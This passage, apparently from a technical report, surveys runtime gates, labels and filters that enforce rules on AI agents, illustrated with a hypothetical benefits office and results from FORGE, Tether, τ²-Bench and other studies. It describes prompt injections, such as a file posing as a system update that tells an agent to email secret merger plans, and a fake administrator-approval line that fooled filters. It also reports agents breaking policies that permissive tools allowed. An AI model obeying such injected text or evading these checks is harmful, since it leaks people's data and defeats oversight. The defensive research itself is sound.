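Permission to open a file doesn't determine where its contents may go afterwards, so the system can also label data, for example as "medical" or "from an outside source", and have the gate check those labels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* lists labels among the facts its gate uses, along with identity and the scope of the session.

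Labels can apply to parts of a record. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels a file's contents, location and size separately, so an agent may be allowed to see that a file exists but not to read it. When the system combines data with different labels, it gives the result a label at least as restrictive as each of them. The benefits office could similarly label the fields of a case separately. An agent changing a bank account needs the claimant's name and current account, so the gate could return those fields and withhold the medical notes.

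This works well for a database with a column for each item, but less well for letters. The claimant's letter on claim 2207 mentions her operation in the same paragraph as her debt, so the whole letter must be labelled "medical". Under rule 3, which keeps medical details inside the system, the gate would block all of it from going to the translation company. A filter or a person could remove the sensitive sentence first, but the result would be only as reliable as that filter or person.

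### When the check has no answer

The Open Agent Passport fails closed by default. If the agent's software cannot reach the policy engine, or the engine finds no policy for an action, the call does not run. Operators can switch the system to fail-open while they develop or migrate it. The log records this override, which is useful because a temporary setting can easily be left on after the work is finished.

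The phrasing of a rule can also affect what happens when a lookup fails. The pseudocode allows a read if the caseload table shows the officer's name. If the table is unavailable and the lookup returns nothing, the gate refuses. If the programmers had instead written "refuse if the claim belongs to another officer", the rule would give the same answer for every assigned claim in normal operation. During an outage, however, an empty result would not trigger a refusal, and the agent could open any file in the office.

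The check also needs a default for cases that no rule covers. The pseudocode blocks them, so a newly installed tool can't be used until somebody writes a rule for it. Sistla and colleagues chose to allow them by default for agents that write software, since those agents run many different harmless commands.

The policy engine can receive facts late even when nothing is broken, so FORGE delays its answer until the engine has received every recorded event that could have led to the proposed call. Without this wait, an agent could read a medical note and propose sending an outside message before the engine had a record of the reading. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that tasks running at the same time inside a single function can still leave the record incomplete.

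For less dangerous calls, the office might accept slightly old facts to keep work moving during an outage. The gate could check read requests against last night's copy of the caseload, at the risk that an officer opens a case that moved to a colleague this morning. Using last night's copy of the approvals table for bank changes would be much riskier, because an officer may have withdrawn an approval since then.

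### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Rules 1 and 2 need only the proposed call and a few current facts, but Rule 3 needs more. For example, one agent might read the claimant's medical notes and send a summary to a second agent, which then proposes to send some text to the translation company. The second agent has never opened a medical file, and nothing in its own list of calls looks wrong.

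*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* deals with this by giving the policy engine three inputs: the agent's path so far, its proposed next step, and a record shared by all agents, which can include the categories of data each has accessed. The shared record would show that the first agent had read medical notes. To enforce rule 3 precisely, the engine must also check whether anything from those notes could have reached the second agent's message.

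FORGE keeps that information in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and a link runs from an earlier event to any later one that may depend on it. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the links backwards and collects everything that could have contributed. It then evaluates rules in Datalog, a small logic language in which each line gives a conclusion followed by the conditions for it. For the benefits office, rule 3 might read:

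```
HasMedical(x) :- ReadMedicalNotes(x).
HasMedical(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasMedical(y).
Deny(x)       :- SendsOutside(x), HasMedical(x).
```

The first line labels the result of reading medical notes. The second passes the label to anything that depends on labelled data. The engine applies this line repeatedly, so the label can pass through any number of messages and agents. The third blocks any outside message that carries the label. In the example, the label passes from the notes to the first agent's summary and then to the second agent's message, which FORGE would block. FORGE also returns a reason, so the agent can try something else. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies it.

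Nobody can tell which earlier sentences influenced a model's output, so FORGE deliberately links each output in the graph to everything in the model's conversation history. Once an agent has read one medical note, everything it then writes in that conversation counts as medical, even a request for a postcode. This avoids missed violations but can block many permitted actions.

Palumbo and colleagues built one privacy rule that judges the text itself. A personal assistant was allowed to tell a manager when someone was free but not why they were busy, and the rule used a language model to check whether a draft reply revealed a reason, such as a doctor's appointment. The rest of the rule is fixed code, but a model makes this judgment, so the whole check is a filter. The researchers acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get through.

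### How FORGE performed

None of FORGE's tests involved government records. The tests involving drug research and the leak of a secret file were small. Palumbo and colleagues tested customer service with τ²-Bench, a collection of simulated airline and shop requests, and ran each task four times on each of three commercial models. AgentDojo tests prompt injection in jobs such as online banking and travel planning.

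| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Leak of a secret file | Successful attacks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drug research, 15 trials | Queries made without approval | 40 | 0 |
| Airline, 50 tasks | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Shop, 114 tasks | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

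In the file experiment, a document disguised as a system update contained instructions for the agent to email secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". A prompt telling the agent not to leak data did not stop the email in any of the five trials. Rules that tracked the data blocked it every time and still let the agent send a legitimate report to a colleague.

The zeros in the table mainly confirm that the software works. FORGE blocks whatever its rules deny, so an agent could break those rules only if a call escaped the wrapper or the recorded facts were wrong. FORGE does not enforce requirements that are missing from its rules. For example, both customer-service policies require the agent to make one tool call at a time, but the FORGE rules left this out. The airline agents made several calls at once in about a third of the turns in which they called tools, with or without FORGE.

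An early version of the work, which called the system PCAS, reported a rise in compliance from 48 to 93 per cent. That result came from only six customer-service tasks, each chosen to provoke a particular kind of violation. The compliance figure was the share of trials the agents passed, so ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a passenger off a booking, also lowered it. Across the full set of 164 tasks, completion rose by about 7 percentage points for airline tasks and 1 point for shop tasks.

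The improvement came mainly where agents had tried to break a rule. FORGE refused at least one call in 33 of the 150 pairings of an airline task with a model, and completion in those pairings rose from 39 to 70 per cent. In the other 117, it stayed at 85 per cent. Refusals that came with a reason apparently helped the agents find a permitted way to finish.

An agent can complete a task and still break the rules, however. τ²-Bench mostly scores the final state of the database. In 17 of the shop trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks. An agent in a benefits office could likewise open several wrong files before making a correct update.

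The trade-off between security and task completion is clearest in AgentDojo, where FORGE nearly eliminated successful attacks but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. A broader policy, which stopped any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the conversation, cut completion to 33 per cent. The agent completed more tasks under the FORGE policy in the table because that policy checked where individual arguments came from. It could allow a payment to an account the user had named, even after the agent had read an untrusted email. The benefits office would need rules at least this specific, since nearly every job there starts with a letter from outside.

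Speed was a smaller problem. In the customer-service tests, the policy engine typically took less than a millisecond to reach a decision. In the other tests, most of the extra time came from agents retrying after a refusal.

### Tether's labels on files

FORGE relies on knowing what each tool does. That is reasonable for `change_bank_account` but not for a tool that runs any program the agent writes, because a short script can read, copy and upload files without naming those actions in the tool call. Tether, designed for such tools, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the program's requests to the operating system, and holds any outgoing network traffic. From these records it works out whether the command read, copied or uploaded something. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise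 it discards both.

Tether keeps its labels on files. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and then repeats the upload command. Copying the inventory gives the file a "sensitive" label, so Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. A check that looked only at the command's text would have to treat both uploads alike. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can check rules against a history of tool calls, but it keeps no lasting labels on files and can follow data through only a limited number of steps.

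Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of agents doing software and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 per cent. Most of the false blocks involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opened secret files even if the agent was not looking for them. When Tether ran out of time on a run, the researchers counted the run as allowed, but this did not hide any missed attacks.

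These figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can model. They exclude attacks that depend on the meaning of the content, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers refined their 24-rule policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so an office with a new policy and unfamiliar work should expect more errors at first. Even at the published rate, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2 per cent of the runs Tether flagged would be attacks.

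Tether can detect and block a connection to a database, but it cannot yet follow data through the queries. This would be a more basic obstacle for a benefits office, because its records are in a database. Tether would suit an agent that runs scripts on exported files better than one that updates claims in the database.

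## What a check can and cannot decide in principle

Better code could close some of the gaps in FORGE and Tether, but other limits would remain however good it was. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a program can enforce if it can only watch another program run and stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a rule that something never happens, but not a rule that something eventually happens. In the benefits office, that result separates rules a gate can guarantee from rules that need a filter, an officer or a reminder.

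### Never and eventually

Schneider's monitor sees each step that a program is about to take and can stop the program first. It has no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. A gate in front of an AI agent works under the same restrictions. The argument runs as follows:

1. The monitor sees only one run, so each run has to pass or fail the rule by itself.
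2. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the run might end before that step.
3. Every breach has to become definite after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. An example is "No agent opens a file from another officer's caseload", since the breach happens at a particular call. The rule "Every claimant eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a monitor can never declare a breach. However long a claimant has waited, the answer could still arrive.

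Every rule the monitor can enforce is a safety property, but it cannot enforce some safety properties.

Schneider also points out that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the intended one. This prevents every breach of the intended rule but also stops some runs that would have been fine. At the extreme, a monitor that stops everything enforces any safety property. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so the benefits office can write a separate gate for each rule. Extra blocking never breaks a safety property, but it can easily break a duty to answer people, because each false block uses up some of the claimant's 28 days.

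### Sorting the office's five rules

Rule 1 limits reading to the officer's own cases, and a gate can decide it from current data. Rule 2 depends on history, because the claimant's confirmation and the second officer's approval must come before the change of bank account. Basin and colleagues (2012) give history-based access rules as an example of what Schneider's monitor can enforce. The office's gate reads the history for rule 2 from tables, but where no table holds it, a gate must follow the run itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that nobody can enforce such a rule before the run starts.

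Rule 3, which keeps medical details inside the system, is harder to check. A letter saying that the claimant "will be off her feet until June" contains no medical term, so a gate with a list of forbidden words would pass it. A filter might catch the paraphrase, but some leaks do not appear in the text at all. Suppose the translation company offers both an ordinary and a confidential service, and the agent removes every medical detail from the letter for claim 2207 before requesting the confidential service. If the agent requests that service only when a file contains medical notes, the company learns something about the claimant's health from the request. The same tool call would reveal nothing about her health if the agent had picked the service at random.

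Schneider uses the same reasoning to argue that a monitor cannot enforce information flow policies exactly. Whether a program has leaked information depends partly on what it would have done in other runs, and the monitor observes only one. It can still enforce a stricter policy. Schneider's example is a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it rejects every attempt to send a message. This rule blocks some harmless messages, and so does FORGE's provenance tracking, which is a finer version of it.

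Rule 4 requires the office to waive a repayment that would cause undue hardship. A gate can confirm that an officer has recorded a finding of hardship, but it can't make the finding. Repaying £640 may be a nuisance for one claimant and use up a month's food money for another, and the database may not contain the facts needed to judge hardship.

Rule 5 is a duty to act. Schneider discusses a similar case, a promise that nobody will wait forever for a resource. Adding a maximum waiting time turns that promise into a safety property, because a breach then happens at a definite time. The 28-day limit does the same for rule 5. But a gate can only block calls, and blocking the agent on day 28 does not give the claimant an answer. Code can detect the breach, or warn an officer a week before it.

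The office can enforce some duties by making a later action depend on them. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, includes rules of the form "this obligation must be met before that release". The benefits office could block an agent from closing a claim until any letter about it has been answered. But the check would never run on a claim that nobody tries to close, so a letter about that claim could still go unanswered.

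### When the facts are certain

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, 2026) adapts Schneider's analysis to agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate must allow or block each action before it happens, and blocking an action has no outside effect. Ray requires that no sequence of proposals get a violation through and that the gate never interfere with a run that complies.

Ray first assumes that the gate always receives correct facts. The gate can then meet both demands if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track which runs are still acceptable. These conditions are sufficient because the gate can follow the run and refuse any step that would make it unacceptable. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows why a safety property is needed. If the gate refuses a payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation was on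 its way, but if it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it has let a violation through.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can suppress and insert actions as well as stop a program. Such a monitor could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived. Ray's gate cannot do this, but Rule 2 avoids the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

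Ray also asks whether software can tell in advance if a set of rules would ever block anything, which would help an office find rules that do nothing. No program can do this for every policy that uses two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the check would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible in general. Software can do the check for a more limited rule language, in which counters only go up and rules never compare one counter with another. That language still covers spending caps, identity checks before access and a ban on sending messages after a user withdraws permission.

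### Misses against false blocks

Rule 3 needs a filter. Suppose the office's filter gives each outgoing letter one of three scores for how likely it is to contain medical details.

| Score | Share of letters with medical details | Share of legitimate letters |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 70% | 3% |
| Medium | 25% | 17% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

The office should start by blocking letters with the scores most typical of violations. High scores are about 23 times as common among violations as among legitimate letters, and medium scores about 1.5 times. Blocking only high-scoring letters misses 30 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of legitimate letters. Blocking medium-scoring letters too reduces misses to 5 per cent but raises false blocks to 20 per cent. To miss nothing, the office would have to block every letter. It can also choose a policy between the first two by blocking all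 high-scoring letters and a random share of medium-scoring ones. With a 60 per cent share, it would miss 15 per cent of violations and wrongly block about 13 per cent of legitimate letters.

Ray uses a theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to show that no check can beat this trade-off using the same information. A second filter that reads the same letter and extracts nothing new would not help. Better information, such as the claimant's file to compare with the letter, might help, though it may make no difference at the miss rate the office wants.

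This theorem covers a single decision, and an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have filters with identical error rates. After a block, one of them behaves safely, while the other may propose a fresh violation. Logs from unguarded runs cannot distinguish them, so an office has to test its agent with the filter switched on. If the office knew how the agent would respond, the best rule would be to block a call when

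λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

Here *p* is the probability that the call is a violation, λ is the harm from letting a violation through, *w* is the harm from blocking a legitimate call, and Γ is the extra future harm from blocking instead of allowing. If a missed violation does 19 times as much harm as a false block, and blocking has no later effects, the office should block any call with at least a 5 per cent chance of being a violation. If each block also leads to later harm equal to that of one more false block, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

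An office may also want a guarantee that misses will be rare. Ray provides one by using a sample of known violations to set the filter's threshold. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-step job below 5 per cent, the filter may miss no more than 0.25 per cent of violations at each step. The method allows for sampling error by counting one extra miss, so the office would need at least 399 known violations, none of them missed. With a smaller sample, it could keep the guarantee only by blocking everything. Setting the threshold on whole jobs instead of single steps would avoid dividing the 5 per cent target by 20, but the sample jobs would have to resemble real ones from start to finish.

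The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the sample, but an attacker will try to make them differ from it. If the attacker's wording raises the miss rate by 2 percentage points at each of the 20 steps, Ray's upper limit on the chance of a miss rises from 5 to 45 per cent.

None of Ray's experiments used government records. In one, 23 language models and dedicated filters judged 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attackers' goals. With a 5 per cent target for misses, the method made every filter block everything. The small sample would be enough to cause this, because Ray set each threshold on half the data and the method counts even zero misses among 18 violations as 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent. With a 10 per cent target, a filter built on Google's Gemma 2 model missed 1 per cent of violations but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of legitimate instructions.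 In a separate test at a fixed threshold, adding a short line that claimed an administrator's prior approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of 11 filters.

Ray also ran a small agent through 949 trials with and without filters. The stricter filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A lighter filter blocked 12 per cent of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a drop that could be due to chance. In paired reruns, a few attacks succeeded only with a filter present, which Ray takes as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next. Larger models working on real case files could produce very different figures. The theorems hold regardless of these experiments if their assumptions are met, but an office would find it hard to show that next year's violations will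 resemble this year's sample.

### Matching rules to checks

Nathalie Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies from fuzzy to strict, by how precisely they are defined, and enforcement from soft to hard, by how reliable it is. Hard enforcement uses ordinary code, and soft enforcement relies on a model. She recommends hard enforcement wherever the definition allows it and accepts soft enforcement for policies that remain fuzzy, such as a ban on flattering the user. Some aims need both. An office can remove names and identity numbers with pattern matching, then use a filter to look for personal details in other forms. Her scheme excludes whole laws, such as the EU's data-protection regulation, because somebody must first break them down into rules that a machine can apply.

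Her main warning concerns strict rules with soft enforcement, especially when developers just write the rule into the model's prompt. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and it is common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in products such as Claude Code and Cursor and found that 5 relied on the model to comply. End users' rules tended to go into these layers, while developers' rules were more likely to reach an engine that enforces them. A caseworker who types "never email the translator" into an agent's settings may therefore be relying on the model to comply, with nothing else to enforce the rule.

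*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) uses four tests to decide whether a check should act while the agent runs. The software must be able to see the event before it happens, the rule must be clear enough to decide, the office must be able to tolerate the intervention, and a later review must come too late. Applied to the benefits office, the tests give these answers:

| Rule | Visible beforehand? | Clear enough for code? | Is blocking tolerable? | Would later review be too late? |
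|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own cases only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Bank account changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Medical details | Partly | No | If false blocks are few | Yes |
| 4. Hardship waivers | Yes | No | If an officer takes over | Often not |
| 5. Reply in 28 days | There is no call to inspect | Yes | No, it adds delay | Yes, after the deadline |

The two schemes lead to similar choices for rules 1 to 4, but sorting rules by precision alone works poorly for rule 5. "Within 28 days" is a strict definition, which in Baracaldo's scheme suggests hard enforcement, but a gate has no action to block when nobody replies in time. Some of the older access-control systems she reviews attach obligations to a decision, and the enforcing software must then carry out an action within a set time. The benefits office could similarly have code send a holding reply on day 27. The code would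 need permission to send letters, and somebody would have to decide whether a holding reply counts as an answer.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* describes its tests as heuristics, so two offices could reasonably disagree about the same case. If an objective fails the tests, the paper assigns it to another layer, such as audits or written responsibilities. It assigns ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default.

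Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies mechanisms instead of policies. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use, and finds that 15 are already available in commercial products. Gates on agent actions and filters on output both get the top rating for readiness. Ansari then considers 12 combinations of adversary and capability, made up of four kinds of adversary at three levels each. Gates are adequate against 2 of these, partly effective against 4 and inadequate against 3, and the other 3 do not apply. Filters are adequate against 2, partly effective against 5 and inadequate against 5. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater who checked seven of the readiness scores agreed on five. Even so, the difference between readiness and effectiveness matters to a buyer, because a filter can be ready to purchase and still be unable to decide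 rule 3 reliably.

### When the law requires judgement

Rule 4 raises a legal problem as well as a technical one. When a public body has a discretion, meaning a choice to make on the facts of each case, English law does not let it replace that choice with a rigid rule. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) lists among the basic requirements of administrative law that a decision-maker must not "fetter" its discretion or, with some exceptions, delegate it. *Fetter of discretion*, from the Hong Kong legal-information service CLIC, explains that a blanket policy is objectionable because it settles the outcome automatically, whatever the facts, so the decision-maker never exercises the discretion.

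Suppose the benefits office applied "undue hardship" through an automated check that refuses a waiver to anyone with more than £1,000 in savings. A claimant who had saved £1,200 for her husband's funeral would be refused before any officer read her letter. The office could lawfully use £1,000 as a guideline, but it would have to be willing to consider her reasons for an exception.

The way the office accepts requests can cause the same problem. Capsticks' *Discretion restated*, a law firm's note on an immigration case, reports that the Court of Appeal allows a policy on how people should apply, but not a rigid refusal to consider applications made without a particular form. The claimant on claim 2207 asked for her waiver in the middle of a letter about her bank account. If the office's software passed on only hardship requests made on the official form, nobody would consider hers.

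More automation could make government decisions more consistent. Sales points out that an official handling welfare claims cannot compare each decision with every earlier one, whereas software can apply the same rule every time. He also warns that automation can make government less responsive to individual circumstances. Marion Oswald, in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, considers how the long-standing English rules on discretion could govern decisions made with the help of algorithms.

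The usual reply to the legal objection is that a check can leave the decision to an officer. It can stop the agent from granting or refusing a waiver and refer the request to the officer, who decides with access to the whole file. The agent's powers are strictly limited, but the officer can still consider what the claimant should get with an open mind. This works for rule 4 as long as every hardship request reaches the officer. If a filter picks out the letters that seem to mention hardship, nobody considers the reasons of the claimants it misses.

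Referral also depends on the officer making a real decision. An officer who approves whatever the agent recommends has in effect handed the discretion to the agent. Ray's theorems cover referral only to a person who always returns a permitted action, so they give no assurance about such an officer.

The office also cannot refer cases and then leave them undecided. The law firm Browne Jacobson cites a 2007 case in which the Home Secretary had put off a whole class of older asylum applications to meet the department's target for new ones. The court held that the policy was an unlawful fetter, even though it only postponed the decisions. If the benefits office sent every hardship request to a queue and told its staff to clear the simple claims first, it could face a similar challenge. Tracking how long each type of referred case waits would give it some warning.

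## Experiments with hand-written checks

Theory shows which rules a gate can decide, but not how often agents break those rules or what they do after a refusal. Three experiments from 2026 give some evidence on these questions. The researchers wrote the checks by hand and measured how well they worked. None involved a government system, and the most informative one concerned airline bookings.

### A simulated airline

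*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the customer-service test that Palumbo and colleagues used for FORGE. The airline version has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets six tools for looking things up, six for changing records, and a written policy on matters such as refunds and baggage. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. There are 50 tasks, and in some of them the customer asks for something the policy forbids.

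The scoring method comes from *τ-bench*, an earlier version of the test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built for an airline and a shop. They wrote each script so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final state of the database. After the conversation, a program compares the actual database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price. The agent gets full marks if both checks pass and none otherwise.

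This scoring is quick and consistent because nobody has to judge the conversation. However, an agent can break a rule and still get full marks, as the FORGE tests showed. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that returns an order without the customer's confirmation.

The simulated customers also make mistakes. Reviewers read 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues and found customer errors in 47 of them. In 13 of those, the error made the task impossible, so even a faultless agent would fail some trials.

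### Tools that accept forbidden requests

The airline's tools enforce some of the rules, such as by returning an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the written policy. For example, the free baggage allowance depends on the cabin and the customer's membership level, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

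*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls a tool "policy-permissive" if it carries out any well-formed request, including one the policy forbids. A cancellation tool might check that a reservation exists and then mark it as cancelled, without checking whether the fare allows cancellation. The tool reports success and the agent tells the customer the reservation is cancelled, so nothing in the transcript looks wrong. If the tool had checked the fare, it would have returned an error and left the reservation unchanged, and the agent could have tried something else.

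Reddy and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to see how common such failures are. Without gates, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 trials. In 78 per cent of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error, so an office that relied on error messages would have missed these mistakes. Not all of them were policy violations, since an agent can book the wrong flight without breaking a rule.

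### Four gates

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, which return a reason to the agent whenever they block a call. The researchers repeated the comparison with new random seeds (the starting values for a model's random choices) and also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2.

| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 trials | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Replication, 750 trials | 30.8% | 43.1% |
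| First test, 26 tasks where a gate blocked a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| First test, 24 tasks where no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| First test, tasks that succeeded in all five trials | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 trials | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates probably caused most of the improvement with GPT-4o mini. Of the 31 extra successes in the first test, 25 came in tasks where a gate had blocked something, and the small rise in the other tasks could be due to chance. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 4 to 21 percentage points.

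The replication makes it less likely that the result was luck, but it used the same 50 tasks. The researchers had written the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on tasks built around that policy, so the gates might do less well on unfamiliar requests. Reddy and colleagues point out that a fairer test would finalize the gates before trying them on new tasks.

In one task, the customer misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 trials, while no configuration without gates managed more than 1 in 16. The gate takes the facts from the database, so the customer's story does not affect the result. Repeating the rule in the agent's prompt would not help, because the agent already has the rule but is relying on false information.

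In another task, the gates repeatedly blocked the agent, and it failed all five trials because it didn't find a permitted way to finish. The airline avoided a bad change, but the customer still didn't get help. The benefits office could avoid such loops by having the software pass a case to an officer after a few refusals.

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stronger instructions in the prompt would have prevented the violations that involved no deception. They also did not separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining the block to the agent, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation, which gives the agent a hint about what to do next.

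### How often each gate was right

The overall improvement hid large differences between the gates. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call in a pool of runs with the reference solution for its task.

| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in that session | 90 | 70 | 78% |
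| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them against policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The four gates together were right in 242 of 302 blocks, or 80 per cent, but without the cancellation gate the figure drops to 57 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the overall success rate would have thought the product worked, even though the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42.

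The audit counts a block as right if the reference solution also avoids the blocked change. A block could therefore count as right even when the policy allowed the change, if the customer didn't want it. Conversely, the read-before-write gate could correctly block an agent that tried to make the right change without first reading the record, but the audit would count that block as wrong because the reference solution includes the change.

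The audit found no errors in the cancellation gate's 161 blocks. This is good evidence that the gate rarely blocks calls wrongly, though weaker than it looks. A true error rate of nearly 2 per cent could by chance produce no errors in 161 independent blocks, and these were not independent because the researchers ran the same tasks many times. The audit also covered only blocked calls, so it doesn't show how often the gate let through calls it should have blocked.

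Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but their removal test only weakly supports this. They began with five gates, the four above and one for basic-economy tickets that they had left out of the main suite. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. If the cancellation gate had produced most of the 12-point gain, removing it should have lowered success by more than 2 points, and differences of this size could easily be noise.

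The gates also fail open, meaning that an action goes ahead if the gate checking it crashes. This suits an experiment, where crashes would otherwise add false blocks and distort the comparison. The researchers describe their gates as a deterministic guarantee against known violations, but the guarantee holds only while the gates are working.

### Where the gates added little

The shop version of τ²-Bench has tools that already enforce many of the shop's rules. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight shop tasks, successes went from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from a mistake in their code that made a gate keep refusing corrected requests the shop's own tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate test of tool use, a gate had nothing to block in 200 tasks.

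FORGE also helped more with airline tasks than with shop tasks, perhaps partly because of the kind of rules involved. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its success rate fell from 33 to 11 per cent on airline tasks but only from 61 to 57 per cent on shop tasks. The agent could handle most shop requests with common sense, but it couldn't guess rules such as an airline's baggage allowance. Benefits rules are probably also hard to guess.

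Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out a gate that duplicates a tool's own check, or building the rule into the tool from the start. For the benefits office, putting the rule in the records system would also apply it to requests that bypass the agent. But the office would have to confirm which rules each tool enforces.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of test cases. On eight airline tasks selected because they had many violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. A supplier who demonstrated a gate on such cases could report accurate figures that still lead an office to expect too much.

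The result with GPT-5.2 is only suggestive. It comes from one unreplicated set of trials, and the confidence interval for the 10-point gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Results got worse on three tasks in which the gates blocked calls. Gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 trials, compared with 83 for GPT-4o mini, so the stronger model apparently broke fewer rules but still broke some. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may need the gates less often.

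### When a language model does the checking

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on a wider range of office work. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios covering customer service, email, calendars, business intelligence, finance and internal knowledge. The agents run on real commercial or open-source frameworks, but the tools return prepared responses. In 182 scenarios, the researchers made those responses misleading or difficult, for example by leaving out data or inserting instructions.

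Three guardrails examine each proposed tool call. One checks its arguments, one looks for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any of them flags a problem, the agent gets feedback and can revise its plan up to twice before the software blocks the call and alerts a person. Naik and colleagues call these guardrails "rule-based", but Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, performs all three checks, so the guardrails are filters.

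The researchers looked most closely at one agent, which used the model Claude Opus 4.5 on the LlamaIndex framework. It originally failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. With the guardrails, it passed 30 of the scenarios it had failed (19.9 per cent) and failed 2 that it had passed (0.5 per cent). Its overall pass rate rose from 74 to about 79 per cent.

The 0.5 per cent figure counts whole scenarios, so it is not a false-block rate for individual calls. If a guardrail wrongly objected to a call and the agent recovered on its next attempt, the scenario would still count as a pass. Officers in a benefits office would notice the delay, and perhaps the cost, of these uncounted objections.

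Across six models, the guardrails raised average scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points over agents with no added defence. Adding safety instructions to the prompt changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the guardrails did better than these instructions for every model. This supports putting checks outside the prompt, even if another language model carries them out.

These gains may be overstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and scored the results, so the guardrails may reflect the same standard of correctness used to test them. The model agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 cases, which supports the scoring but doesn't remove this overlap. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three frameworks in the benchmark.

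Many of the failures were also hard for a gate to prevent. About 46 per cent of this agent's failures on LlamaIndex involved leaving out a necessary tool call. A guardrail that runs before each call can detect a missing step if the agent proposes a later one, but it never runs if the agent writes its answer without calling any tool. Rule 5 in the benefits office has the same problem.

### One policy in three forms

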